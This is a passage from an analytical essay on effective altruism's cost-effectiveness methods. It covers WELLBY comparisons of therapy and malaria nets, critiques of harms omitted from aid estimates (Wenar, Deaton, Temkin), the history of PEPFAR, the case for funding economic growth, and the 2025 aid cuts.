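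The institute's 2026 update, *Living review of WELLBY cost effectiveness analyses*, covers a somewhat different set of 24 charities. The nine that work in poorer countries average $30 per WELLBY, and the 15 British ones average $1,204, about 40 times as much. The ratio is smaller than before partly because the institute now uses an average less sensitive to extreme values and compares all nine charities in poorer countries with the British ones. One charity from the earlier list, NEPI, lost its recommendation after financial irregularities.

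### Why national averages would not move

If StrongMinds treated 400,000 people in a year, 70% of them in Uganda, and each treatment produced its 1.8 WELLBYs within that year, the total for Uganda would be about 500,000 WELLBYs. Spread over roughly 50 million Ugandans, that is an average of about 0.01 points on the ladder.

A survey of 1,000 people can't detect a change that small. The institute uses a standard deviation of 2.37 points for low-income countries, which gives the survey's average a margin of error of about 0.15 points. To detect a rise of 0.01 points reliably, pollsters would need to interview around three-quarters of a million people before the programme and the same number afterwards.

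More money wouldn't raise national averages of life satisfaction much. If GiveWell had spent all of the $427 million it directed in 2025 on therapy at the institute's current rate, it would have bought about 17 million WELLBYs, or 0.014 points for each person in sub-Saharan Africa. Other factors have much larger effects on national averages. *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025) relates these averages to income per head, healthy life expectancy and whether people have someone to count on, among other things.

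Saving lives shows up even less in these figures. A child who survives malaria and grows up about as satisfied as everyone else leaves the national average unchanged, however valuable that life is. Critics are right that the movement has not made any country measurably happier, but this would be true even if every charity had performed as its supporters hoped.

### Saving a life or improving one

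To compare nets with therapy in WELLBYs, an evaluator has to decide how much a year of life is worth. The simplest method is:

WELLBYs per death averted = (average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

The neutral point is the score at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not living. Nobody knows what that score is. GiveWell used 0.5 in its 2023 assessment, and the institute gives results for a range of values.

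The next table uses the institute's assumptions that people saved from malaria would score 4.95 on average and live another 50 years. The cost is GiveWell's recent average of $5,500 per life saved by nets.

| Neutral point | WELLBYs per death averted | WELLBYs per $1,000 spent on nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 248 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 223 | 40 |
| 2 | 148 | 27 |
| 4 | 48 | 9 |
| 5 | −3 | −0.5 |

If StrongMinds' therapy produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, as the institute estimates, nets do more good per dollar if the neutral point is 0, therapy does more if it is 2, and the two are equal at about 0.55. On GiveWell's lower estimate of 17 for therapy, nets stay ahead until the neutral point reaches about 3.1. With the institute's estimate for therapy and the $4,100 per death averted that GiveWell expects for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the break-even point rises to about 1.7.

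With a neutral point of 5, saving an average life in these countries would count as slightly harmful, which hardly anyone would accept. That is a reason to reject high neutral points, and perhaps to distrust a method that can produce such a result.

The age at which people die raises a separate problem. The formula assumes deprivationism, the view that death is bad because of the good life it takes away, so the death of a baby is about the worst there is. On another view, the time-relative interest account, death is less bad for someone with little psychological connection to their own future. Suppose that connection grows steadily from nothing at birth. For a two-year-old who would otherwise live to 70, with a neutral point of 0.5 and the same $5,500 cost, the results are:

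- 55 WELLBYs per $1,000 on the deprivationist view, which puts nets ahead of therapy
- 22 if the connection is complete at age five, which puts therapy ahead
- about 5 if it is complete only at age twenty, which puts even cash ahead of nets

A milder version makes less difference. In a comment on the forum version of *Talking through depression*, one of the institute's researchers estimated that, with a neutral point of 0, nets produce 91 WELLBYs per $1,000 on the deprivationist view and 78 if the connection is complete at age two.

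A third position, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is that death isn't bad for the person who dies. On this view, the only benefits of nets are the grief they spare families and the income they add. The institute's 2022 estimate of those benefits was about 6 WELLBYs per $1,000, less than its estimate for cash.

More data on happiness can't show which of these views is right. Respondents to GiveWell's survey in Ghana and Kenya valued young children's lives very highly, which gives funders some reason not to discount those lives. In 2023 the Happier Lives Institute added the Against Malaria Foundation to StrongMinds as a top charity. The institute now recommends only charities that it values for improving lives and, because of these philosophical complications, leaves programmes that mainly save lives out of its living review.

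### How little money follows happiness measures

The Happier Lives Institute's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) counts about $2.52 million in donations that the institute's work influenced in 2025. That equals 0.6% of what GiveWell directed that year. Only $148,650 passed through the institute. Another $1.93 million went through partners, including $779,000 from the Bloom Wellbeing Fund, and charities reported the rest. The true total may be higher, because the institute can't trace donors who follow its advice without telling anyone. Some of these donors would probably have given to the same charities anyway.

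GiveWell has not adopted WELLBYs as its main measure. Cohen saw advantages in using them as a second line of evidence, but they made little difference to his assessment of StrongMinds. He estimated that it was 20% as valuable as more nets when measured in DALYs, and about 25% as valuable when measured by life satisfaction.

The institute also estimates that its own work was worth 121 WELLBYs for every $1,000 it spent in 2025. It assumes that the donors it influenced would otherwise have given to GiveDirectly. If some of them would have bought malaria nets, the gain from persuading them could be much smaller, or negative, depending on the neutral point.

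## Harms and political side effects left out of the estimates

Whether evaluators count deaths averted or points of life satisfaction, they mostly measure what happens to the people a programme reaches. Several critics argue that aid also has costs for neighbours, clinics and governments, and that nobody subtracts them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Aid affects people and institutions outside the group whose outcomes evaluators measure.
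2. Some of those effects are harmful.
3. Cost-effectiveness estimates omit the harms or give them too little weight.
4. The missing harms are large enough to change the verdict on a programme.

Hardly anyone denies that aid can do harm, and GiveWell mentions many examples on its own pages. The dispute is over how large the harms are, and the critics offer very few numbers.

### Wenar's missing death count

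The best-known version of this criticism is "The Deaths of Effective Altruism", which the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published in Wired in March 2024. Wenar complained that GiveWell's front page gave only the number of lives it thought it had saved, and wrote that "a more honest front page" would also give the number of deaths it believed it had caused. In one of his examples, bandits seeking a charity's money killed people. He compared aid to a drug that doctors still prescribe despite its known side effects. He did not conclude that aid fails, but he objected to people who talk as though it had no side effects.

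In *Leif Wenar's The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), a discussion on the movement's forum, GiveWell replied that its recommendations already account for side effects and that most of the facts Wenar cited were on its website. This only partly answers his complaint that harms appear in the reports but not in the headline total.

Subtracting the killings would barely change the total. One commenter in the discussion calculated that two killings for every $100,000 donated would raise the programme's cost per life saved from $4,559 to $4,776. That increase corresponds to one killing per $100,000, and two would raise the cost to about $5,016, but both rates are absurdly high. Even a hundred killings would offset only 0.2% of the roughly 45,000 deaths that GiveWell expects its grants to the vaccination charity New Incentives to prevent.

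The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a different objection in the forum discussion of Wenar's follow-up, *Open Letter to Young EAs*. He said Wenar had asked readers to picture the harm they might do by acting, but not the likelier harm of doing nothing. Chappell expected more children to die of malaria if the article put donors off. GiveWell's average for nets is $5,500 per life saved, so each $1 million withheld would mean about 180 more deaths. Another participant answered that Wenar had only urged people to weigh side effects, and that his readers might give to other good charities instead.

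Some of Wenar's sympathisers think saving one person doesn't cancel killing another, so the size of the harm isn't the main issue. One commenter wanted GiveWell to publish separate tallies of benefits and harms for roughly this reason. Most people accept a rule like this for harm that someone inflicts directly. But a rule that covered every unintended and indirect harm would also forbid building a road, because some drivers will crash on it.

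In *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024), the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, took Wenar's central premise to be that development aid generally does more harm than good. That goes further than what Wenar wrote, but Quiggin was right that the argument applies as much to government aid and older charities as to effective altruism.

### Fishing nets, and how GiveWell treats doubtful harms

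People sometimes fish with bed nets, which then don't protect anyone from mosquitoes. GiveWell already allows for this loss, since it assumes in its model for Uganda that people use only 63% of the nets. But the fine mesh may also catch young fish and deplete the stock. GiveWell leaves that possibility out of its model, along with other effects that it expects to be very small, can't interpret or has counted elsewhere.

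MacAskill, in *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism*, notes that the best-known press report on fishing with bed nets relied on a single study along Lake Tanganyika, which did not show that nets had depleted the fish. He adds that over 80% of the Against Malaria Foundation's nets are hanging six months after a campaign. Distribution partners conduct those surveys, and a programme's own monitoring can be badly wrong, as it was for the chlorine dispensers. However, the outside interviewers whom GiveWell hired in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found no more misuse than its model assumed. People also eat the extra fish, so even beside a lake it isn't obvious whether net fishing does more harm than good.

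MacAskill concedes that bed nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance, and that free nets may undercut local sellers. Resistance seems more serious because it also makes other people's nets less effective. GiveWell's deduction for resistance lowers the expected benefit of today's nets but doesn't count the harm from the resistance each campaign adds.

GiveWell combines the extra benefits and downsides outside its main calculation into one adjustment. In Uganda, this adds 38% to the programme's value, with a range of 26% to 51%. A donor who reads only the summary can't tell how much harm the benefits are offsetting.

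An entry to GiveWell's 2022 criticism contest, *GiveWell’s approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors*, identified a bias in these adjustments. When the evidence for an effect is weak, GiveWell moves its estimate towards zero, which is cautious for benefits but makes a programme look better when the effect is a harm. If staff suspect a harm worth 10% of a programme's value but halve the deduction because they are unsure, the programme scores about 6% higher than it would with the full deduction. Greater uncertainty about the harm would raise the score further.

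*Effective Altruism's Blind Spot* proposes tracking people whom the programme doesn't reach and deducting something for every plausible harm, even when nobody can measure it well. The tracking is a good idea. The automatic deduction is riskier, because a charity would lose funding whenever a critic thought of another plausible harm.

### How much hidden harm would cancel a net programme

In December 2024, GiveWell granted the Against Malaria Foundation $96 million, which will pay for about 35 million nets. GiveWell expects the nets to prevent about 27,000 deaths. Harms left out of that estimate would have to cause about one death for every 1,300 nets to offset the lives saved.

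In the Nigerian calculation, nets prevent nearly four deaths a year for every 1,000 young children. A harm that caused as many deaths would raise the average risk of death for young children in sub-Saharan Africa by about a quarter. Because the trials of nets counted child deaths from all causes, their results already include any deadly effect on children in the villages studied. But the trials could not detect harm in another district, or harm that builds up over decades. They would also miss any damage to the national government, because villages with and without nets shared the same one.

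Hidden harms could also reduce incomes. By GiveWell's weights, the grant is worth as much as doubling the consumption of about 4 million very poor people for a year. If equal percentage losses matter equally, that benefit would be cancelled if about 26 million equally poor people each lost a tenth of their consumption for a year. That is two-thirds of the number of people who would sleep under the nets, based on GiveWell's assumptions about net use in Uganda.

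Smaller harms could still change a funding decision:

| Result for the grant | Hidden harm needed, as a share of the estimated benefit |
|---|---|
| Score falls from 14 to 8, the bar when GiveWell made the grant | 43% |
| Score falls to 6, the bar since 2026 | 57% |
| No better than GiveDirectly's cash programme | 71% to 79% |
| No benefit left | 100% |

These figures use the grant's average score, but scores for individual places ranged from 9 to 19. Where the score was 9, a hidden harm of 11% would have been enough to put the nets below the bar of 8. A well-measured harm of 10% or 20% would therefore be a reason to move money out of the weakest locations, even if the nets still did more good than harm.

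GiveWell admits that it has not explicitly considered whether its grants change other funders' longer-term plans, an omission that might be large. It thinks some funders may already expect it to pay. It does deduct 10% to 16%, depending on the place, for the chance that others would have paid for these campaigns. In the Nigerian example, total displacement would have to reach about two-thirds of the benefit before the score fell below 6.

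### Governments that answer to donors

In July 2015 *Boston Review* published a response to an essay by Singer from Angus Deaton, a Princeton economist who won the Nobel prize later that year. Deaton argued that children in poor countries die because governments neglect disorganised health systems and have earned their citizens' distrust, not for lack of a few thousand dollars. In his view, large flows of aid let rulers ignore what their citizens need and want, so aid can save some children now while weakening the politics that would save many more. He added that randomised trials can't detect this, because they measure only a programme's immediate effects.

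Deaton's example was Rwanda, where President Paul Kagame had provided health care for mothers and children and become a favourite of donors. Deaton accused him of "farming" Rwandan children, letting more of them live in exchange for support for his oppressive rule. Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, answered angrily in *Angus Deaton’s Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015). She pointed out that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that maternal mortality had fallen at an unprecedented rate. Deaton, however, had assumed that the health programmes worked. One country's history can't show whether Kagame would have ruled less harshly without the aid.

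Deaton exempts much of what GiveWell funds from his criticism of aid. Singer quotes him as writing in *The Great Escape* (2013) that the case for aid to fight diseases such as HIV/AIDS or smallpox "is strong". MacAskill quotes a passage from the same book in which Deaton credits health campaigns with saving millions of lives.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2015) made a related argument about services in *Response to 'The logic of effective altruism'*. If vigilantes took over policing, people might welcome them at first, then wonder why they should pay for the police. Acemoglu thinks something similar can happen when outsiders provide health care. Citizens stop relying on the state, the state has less reason to improve, and trust in the state becomes harder to build. He named Pakistan, Nigeria and Haiti as places where relations between state and society were already strained. He also said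 his objections would have little force while effective altruists remained a small group.

GiveWell's grants are small compared with national budgets. The $427 million it directed in 2025 comes to about 35 cents for each person in sub-Saharan Africa, too little to free any government from its need for taxpayers. Dependence on donors is a greater risk in malaria control, because foreign money pays for most of it. Chad's government, for example, had promised to fund campaigns in two areas with little malaria, but the Against Malaria Foundation doubted that the money would appear.

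The foundation, however, supplies national malaria programmes rather than replacing them. Those programmes run the net campaigns, and the foundation, which had 15 employees in October 2025, generally employs nobody in the countries that receive its nets.

One experiment directly tested whether aid misleads citizens about their leaders. In *The Nobel Prize in Economics and the Dangers of Foreign Aid*, the Yale economist Mushfiq Mobarak describes a sanitation programme in rural Bangladesh, with data on 18,000 households. The Gates Foundation funded the programme, and the researchers randomly chose which villages would benefit. Local politicians, who had no say in the choice, began spending more time in those villages and asked to speak at the ceremonies. Villagers there then rated the politicians more highly than people in the other villages did.

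The effect disappeared when villagers had accurate information. In one version of the programme, the researchers drew lots for the subsidies in public, and winners gave their leaders no more credit than losers did. Where villagers had already been misled, a gentle explanation completely reversed the effect, even among neighbours the researchers had not visited.

The experiment is good evidence that politicians take credit for aid and that a cheap remedy can work. But it covered only four sub-districts, as Mobarak acknowledges, and it measured opinions of leaders, so it doesn't show whether governments spend less on health when donors spend more. The remedy might also worsen the problem Acemoglu describes, since telling villagers that a foreign foundation paid for their toilets gives them less reason to expect services from the state.

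The aid cuts of 2025 offer a rough test of whether governments step in when donors leave. Total malaria funding fell by about $430 million that year, so governments did not immediately fill the gap. One year cannot settle the question, because budgets take time to change and Deaton's argument is about how states develop over decades. But the shortfall suggests that, even if he is right, people would suffer serious harm before their governments replaced the aid.

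### Staff who leave, and small harms that add up

The philosopher Larry Temkin worries about aid's effects on both governments and staff in *Being Good in a World of Need*, an article he expanded into a 2022 book. Temkin helped start two university chapters of Giving What We Can, an effective altruism group. He points out that aid groups can pay more than a poor country's public services, so a good nurse may leave a clinic to become an administrator for a charity, or a teacher may become its driver. Nobody reports the loss to the clinic or school when the charity describes what its new employees achieve.

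Temkin doesn't claim that the losses outweigh the gains, and he acknowledges that he offers no empirical evidence. MacAskill replies that the same worries would apply to buying goods from poor countries, since foreign companies also hire skilled people and sometimes bribe officials. He also counts more than 150 uses of "possible", "may", "might" and similar words in Temkin's article.

Net campaigns are less likely than most aid to draw staff away permanently, because government programmes do the distribution, but they still take up government workers' time. GiveWell's cost of $4.25 per net in Uganda excludes the government's in-kind contribution, and GiveWell deducted only 0.19% for drawing other actors' spending into the campaign. If the government's contribution were worth another $1 per net, the full cost would be 24% higher and the cost per death averted would rise from about $5,000 to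 $6,200, an increase far too small to cancel the benefit.

Temkin also asks whether donations that are each justified could do harm together, and he adapts Singer's pond to show how. A woman sees a child drowning in a reservoir that supplies a million people. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she dives in wearing it, the battery will leak a trace of poison into the water. Most people think she should dive, because a tiny harm to each of a million people matters less than a ruined life. But if 30,000 others face the same choice and dive, the water may become so toxic that the result is worse than 30,000 children with brain damage. Similarly, many donations might together weaken a government, even if the effect of each is too small to notice.

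MacAskill answers that the problem arises only if one donation's total harm to everyone exceeds its total benefit. Suppose a donation saves a child's life, worth 116 of GiveWell's units, and harms each of 100 million citizens by a millionth of a unit. The total harm is 100 units, so even a thousand such donations do more good than harm. If the harm to each citizen is two millionths of a unit, the total is 200 units, and even the first donation does more harm than good.

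This is a good answer as long as harms add up linearly. A health ministry might cope with five charities but fail under fifty, in which case the fiftieth would do far more damage than the first. MacAskill allows for that possibility but sees no evidence for it, and Temkin gives none. The example also shows that evaluators can do little about such harms, because no survey could distinguish one millionth of a unit from two millionths.

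Temkin does not advise people to stop giving. He observes that the worst-governed countries already have unresponsive governments, so withholding aid may only leave their people to suffer without help. He is also reluctant to abandon people who need help now in order to do more total good in the long run.

### Movements that trials can't score

The philosopher Alice Crary (2024) doubts that the method deserves to be called "reason and evidence". She argues that combining randomised trials with the measures of welfare economics is a highly technical programme, not what people ordinarily mean by those words. She has long objected that such a method misjudges movements for justice. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, Iason Gabriel attributes some of the resistance from aid workers and activists to competition between charities, but also to questions the movement has not resolved.

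A campaign for land rights may take 20 years, involve thousands of people and succeed after a change of government. It has no comparison group, and nobody can say what share of the victory a particular $1,000 bought, so any figure for its cost per life saved would be close to arbitrary. The absence of such campaigns from GiveWell's list is therefore no evidence that they achieve less than bed nets, though Crary's objection doesn't show that they achieve more.

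Singer answered in 2015 that evidence for a better strategy can't refute effective altruism, because effective altruists would then adopt that strategy. He accepted that trials can't assess large political reforms, and said that effective altruists would estimate the reforms' chances of success instead. This defends the principle, but it doesn't help a campaign whose effects leave no evidence that an evaluator would accept. If the campaign's victory eventually gives a region better clinics, national statistics will show fewer deaths, but no evaluator will be able to credit the campaign's donors with preventing them.

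## Whether ranking by cost per outcome misses larger gains

Some poor countries have quickly become healthier or richer, and critics ask why effective altruists' methods don't favour whatever caused these gains. Their two best examples are American funding for HIV treatment in Africa and economic growth. Many health economists considered the HIV funding poor value at the time. Growth has reduced poverty far more than any charity has, but it can't be tested in a trial.

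### The AIDS programme that looked like poor value

In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS, mainly by buying drugs for two million people in Africa and the Caribbean. The programme became PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. The drugs, called antiretrovirals, suppress HIV, but patients have to take them for life.

HIV prevention looked much cheaper than treatment. *Cost-effectiveness of HIV/AIDS interventions in Africa* (Creese, Floyd and colleagues, 2002) converted the results of 24 studies into cost per DALY averted. Screening blood for transfusion, or giving condoms to high-risk groups while treating their other sexual infections, could avert a DALY for as little as $1. Antiretrovirals cost several hundred dollars per DALY averted.

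In a second analysis that year, Elliot Marseille, Paul Hofmann and James Kahn estimated that six kinds of prevention cost an average of $12.50 per DALY averted, and treatment $350. On those figures, $1 million would avert 80,000 DALYs through prevention and about 2,900 through treatment. The $350 covered only a year's generic drugs, not clinics or staff. According to UCSF (2002), the university where Marseille worked, the argument was explicitly based on a shortage of money. The new Global Fund had commitments worth a fifth of what prevention and treatment would need each year. Marseille added that a dime a day from every American would pay for prevention and a good deal of treatment.

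PEPFAR chose treatment anyway, and adult deaths fell. Eran Bendavid and colleagues used people's survey answers about their siblings to compare nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with 18 where it did not. Between 2003 and 2008, yearly deaths per 1,000 adults fell from 8.3 to 4.1 in the first group and from 8.5 to 6.9 in the second. *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality* (Hein, Bagenda and Luo, 2020) repeated the analysis and got almost the same figures. After adjustment for other differences, PEPFAR was associated with 16% lower odds of death (interval 1% to 28%).

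An earlier study by Herbert Duber and colleagues found no effect between 2000 and 2006. When Hein and colleagues limited Bendavid's data to those years, the estimate barely changed, at 13%, but the interval now included zero. Hein and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to Duber's use of national totals rather than individual records. The shorter period also left little time for the drugs to work, since PEPFAR's first full year was 2004.

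A newer study covers a longer period, but its estimates are harder to believe. *Assessing the impact of the president's emergency plan for AIDS relief* (Gaumer, Luan and colleagues, 2024) compared 90 recipient countries with 67 others and estimated that PEPFAR cut deaths from all causes by 10% to 21% between 2004 and 2018. In the 30 countries that got the most money per person, the estimated reduction was 17% to 27%. But the models also estimate a reduction of 6% to 14% in the 30 countries that got the least, where PEPFAR spent about 22 cents per person over the 15 years. So little money can't plausibly have had that effect. The estimates probably reflect other differences between the countries, since the comparison countries were healthier and had smaller families and almost no HIV. Bendavid's comparison is more convincing because HIV was common in both groups of countries.

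### Whether the budget was fixed

In the Center for Global Development's *How Economists got Africa’s AIDS Epidemic Wrong* (2023), the economist Justin Sandefur argues that the analysts were wrong to treat the aid budget and drug prices as fixed. They compared treatment with the best other use of the same money, but that money might not have been available for anything else. Of the $15 billion Bush requested, $10 billion was new. American foreign aid had stayed near $20 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, for half a century. By the end of Bush's presidency it was about $35 billion, though much of the increase went to rebuilding Iraq.

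Drug prices also fell. The table assumes, as Marseille did for simplicity, that a year of drugs averts one DALY, and it keeps the cost of prevention at $12.50 per DALY. The drug prices for 1997 to 2006 come from Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a longer version of Sandefur's argument, and the last two come from the Global Fund (2023).

| Year | Price of a year's treatment | Cost relative to prevention |
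|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $20,000 | 1,600 to 1 |
| 2003 | $300 | 24 to 1 |
| 2006 | $150 | 12 to 1 |
| 2017 | about $75 | 6 to 1 |
| 2023 | under $45 | under 3.6 to 1 |

As Sandefur acknowledges, most of the fall in drug prices came before PEPFAR existed, when activists and generic manufacturers found ways around patents. PEPFAR's large orders probably helped lower prices afterwards. Even at the 2023 price, treatment would be less cost-effective than prevention if the 2002 estimates for prevention were right.

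New money doesn't reverse the ranking by itself either. Suppose that a share d of the treatment budget comes out of some other programme. Treatment then does more good overall only if

d < (cost per DALY of the other programme) ÷ (cost per DALY of treatment)

If the other programme is prevention at $12.50 per DALY and treatment costs $350 per DALY, treatment comes out ahead only if d, the share of the money that isn't new, is below 3.6%. For PEPFAR it was about a third, because $5 billion of the $15 billion was not new. Tripling the money can make up for a threefold difference in cost per DALY, but here the difference is 28-fold. Sandefur's argument works if the $5 billion would otherwise have gone to aid that cost more than about $117 per DALY. That is quite likely, since governments seldom spend aid on the cheapest health programme available. PEPFAR's own early prevention work promoted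 abstinence, which did little to change behaviour.

The analysts also had some of the facts wrong. The economist Emily Oster, who wrote in *Forbes* that "treating HIV doesn't pay", estimated in a 2005 paper that treating other sexual infections would prevent HIV for under $80 a case. She relied on a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, where such treatment cut new HIV infections by 40%. According to Asterisk, a later review of nine trials found that only Mwanza's succeeded, and two of the failures had been published before Oster's paper. Antiretrovirals also turned out to almost stop patients from passing on the virus, so treatment was also prevention. These were errors in the inputs, like GiveWell's guess about vitamin A coverage in Nigeria, and could have been corrected without changing the method.

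With hindsight, PEPFAR might have passed GiveWell's test. By its own estimate, it has saved 25 million lives. Congress had appropriated about $100 billion for it by 2023, which comes to $4,000 per life, close to GiveWell's figure for malaria nets. If PEPFAR actually saved 10 million lives, the cost is $10,000 per life.

Several of Sandefur's colleagues disagreed with him in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?*. Malaria prevention and childhood vaccines were also feasible and effective in 2003, they wrote, and nobody can be sure that only AIDS drugs could have attracted new money. Prices could also have fallen for other products, as they later did for hepatitis C treatment (by 90%) and pneumococcal vaccine (by 43%). If PEPFAR was the best choice, its planners "got lucky", because they never compared it with the alternatives.

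That reply seems right about the method. People remember PEPFAR because it worked, and a fair test of ignoring cost-effectiveness would also have to count the expensive programmes that failed. Sandefur himself agreed, in a forum discussion, that "always go for a big push" would be far too simple a lesson. But he is still right on the narrower point that an analyst advising a government should estimate how much of the money is really available for something else, rather than assume that all of it is.

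PEPFAR's effect on national death rates is also visible mostly because of the programme's size. In 2008 the nine countries in Bendavid's study received an average of $240 million each in HIV aid. GiveWell's $427 million in 2025, spread evenly over the 32 countries where it funded programmes, would be about $13 million each.

### The growth objection

The development economist Lant Pritchett makes a broader version of the complaint in *Alleviating Global Poverty* (2018). He calculates that a programme that gave a family at the World Bank's poverty line 10% more income would be worth $277 a year. A low-skilled worker who moves from a poor country to the United States gains about $17,000 a year. His first recommendation is therefore to let more people migrate, but he also argues that long spells of rapid growth reduce poverty far more than targeted programmes do.

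Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead (2020) brought the argument to effective altruists in a forum post, *Growth and the case against randomista development*. ("Randomistas" are economists who favour randomised trials.) They start with Graduation, one of the best-tested anti-poverty programmes, which gives very poor families an asset such as livestock, along with training and support. It returns about $1.60 in income for every dollar spent, so spending $1 billion in Ethiopia, a country of 100 million people, would raise average income by a one-off $16. By comparison, India's growth accelerations after 1991 and 2002 were worth about $3.6 trillion in extra output.

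They use an example from Pritchett to connect a donor to the $3.6 trillion. The Ford Foundation helped fund ICRIER, an Indian think tank that argued for economic reform. If Ford gave $36 million, the return depends on the chance that the grant was decisive for the think tank, multiplied by the chance that the think tank was decisive for policy. The first two rows below are Pritchett's. The third keeps his pessimistic odds but uses Vietnam's growth after 1989, the median episode in his data, worth $6,914 for each of roughly 65 million people. In the last row, success is ten times less likely.

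| Growth episode | Grant decisive for think tank | Think tank decisive for policy | Value of the growth | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, optimistic | 50% | 10% | $3.6 trillion | $5,000 |
| India, pessimistic | 10% | 1% | $3.6 trillion | $100 |
| Vietnam | 10% | 1% | $450 billion | about $12 |
| Vietnam, longer odds | 10% | 0.1% | $450 billion | about $1.20 |

Hillebrandt and Halstead assume seasonal malaria medicine is about three times as good as Graduation, equivalent to a return of around $5. They accept that the two approaches have similar value under the assumptions in the third row. A dollar of national income also does less good than a dollar for a family in extreme poverty, which narrows the gap further.

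The answer depends on the two percentages, and nobody has measured either. India liberalised in 1991 during a balance-of-payments crisis, which might have forced reform whatever a think tank said. Choosing India after it boomed also relies on hindsight, as does choosing PEPFAR after it worked. Advice can also do harm. In Pritchett's data, the 20 largest growth accelerations and decelerations were worth plus $30 trillion and minus $35 trillion respectively. If a grant has a 1% chance of bringing about a boom and a 0.9% chance of bringing about an equally large slump, its expected value is nine-tenths lower than it would be with no risk of a slump.

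Some economists doubt that anyone knows how to raise growth. Chris Blattman, who runs trials himself, said that the case for growth advocacy rests "partly on faith". Pritchett answers that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed policy in order to grow, partly on economists' advice, and then grew. He concedes that recommended reforms seemed to fail in Latin America and parts of the former Soviet bloc. This is a decent answer to the view that economists know nothing about growth, but it shows only that governments can raise it. A foreign donor has to change what a government does, and the government might have made the same change anyway. Aid transfers have a poor record of raising growth. The Cato Institute's *Alleviating Global Poverty*, a summary of Pritchett's paper, says they don't appear to explain most differences in growth.

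Part of the argument rests on confusing charities' total contribution with their value for money. Hillebrandt and Halstead cite a survey in which 4,000 people in three Indian states explained how they had escaped poverty. Three named help from a charity, and one named winning the lottery. They also note that nobody ranks deworming among the top thousand causes of economic growth. Both observations concern the total contribution, which can be tiny even if every dollar does a great deal of good.

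Still, the potential gains are so large that a donor would need a good reason to ignore them. Catherine, a GiveWell staff member, replied to the post that grants to promote growth would be particularly hard to assess because growth results from so many interacting policies. GiveWell planned to start with health regulation, such as rules on lead paint, pesticides and air pollution.

### What funders tried

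Coefficient Giving was also sceptical at first, but after two years of research and more than 50 interviews with experts, it decided to spend at least $30 million on economic growth over three years. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim (2024) explain the decision in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. They thought a small, fast funder could make risky grants that would be too small for the World Bank, whose average project is about $90 million.

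One early grant paid $500,000 for Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, and a research team to advise the state of Tamil Nadu. The state has since adopted two of the team's proposals for its electricity market. Tamil Nadu has 76 million people, so a 1% chance of raising average income by one dollar for one year would be worth $760,000, more than the grant. But a one-dollar change in a state's average income would be too small to detect, let alone trace to an adviser. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues admit that they may never know whether such grants raise growth, and that meetings and new laws can be misleading signs of progress.

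The same funder has gone further with problems that involve both medicine and economics. Results so far are mostly laws and promises, judging by Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

- **Lead.** A joint fund has raised over $100 million, where philanthropists previously spent $10–15 million a year. In Bangladesh a ban on turmeric coloured with lead was followed by a fall of about 30% in blood lead in tested samples. That is the best measured result in the area, but it came from earlier research, and the fund is paying to extend the work to other countries.
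- **Air quality.** Ghana passed a law on air pollution after a grantee paid for monitors in the industrial city of Tema. Coefficient Giving says that small monitoring grants "appear to have catalyzed" laws or plans in at least three African countries. It gives no figures for cleaner air.
- **Drug prices.** The Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated the price of a course of treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis down from $400 to $310, and expects this to save about $45 million through 2028.
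- **Aid policy.** A coalition that one grantee helped to organise asked the European Commission to raise a proposed budget from €110 billion to €200 billion. The larger figure went into the Commission's draft, which still has to survive negotiation.

The tuberculosis grant applies a lesson about prices from PEPFAR's history, and its effect is easy to check against an invoice. The aid-policy grant has far more money at stake, but nobody can say how much the coalition mattered. Grants to American and European policy institutes have the same problem. A separate growth fund began making grants only in mid-2025, too recently to judge. Cheney (2025) reports in *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies test new ways to spur economic growth* that the Gates Foundation is trying similar work.

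### The aid cuts of 2025

Politicians can cut aid budgets as well as raise them. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid and began to dismantle USAID, the agency that delivered much of it. That summer Daniella Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* that the cuts, if they lasted, would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of roughly 8 to 20 million. About 4.5 million of those deaths would be among children under five. They based the projection on differences in mortality between countries that had received more American aid and those that had received less, so it has some of the same weaknesses as Gaumer's estimate. The Gates Foundation's projection, published in December 2025 and covering cuts by all donors, was lower, at about 200,000 more deaths of young children in 2025 than in 2024. The *Lancet* projection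 implies an average of about 750,000 additional deaths of young children a year, though over a longer period.

GiveWell responded with 25 grants totalling $53 million. Two-thirds of the money went to preventing and treating malaria, and most of the rest to malnutrition and syphilis. Some grants bought supplies or kept programmes running, while others guaranteed payments or paid for advisers to governments. At GiveWell's rough average of $5,000 per life saved, the grants would save about 11,000 people. That is around a twentieth of the Gates Foundation's figure for one year, and less than a thousandth of the *Lancet* total. The malaria grants, about $36 million, equalled 8% of that year's drop in global malaria funding.

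Private money is far from able to replace government funding, as HIV treatment shows. About 19 million people in poorer countries were taking the standard HIV pill in 2023. At $45 per person, the pills alone would cost about $855 million a year, twice what GiveWell directed to all causes in 2025. Mead Over, an economist who had wanted more emphasis on prevention, warned in 2010 that people already on treatment would have a claim to continued support, which would leave less for preventing new infections. Sandefur presents that warning as another case of assuming a fixed budget. It looks more reasonable now that the budget has shrunk, because patients who lose their drugs become ill again, while the cuts don't undo the benefit of having prevented an infection in 2005.

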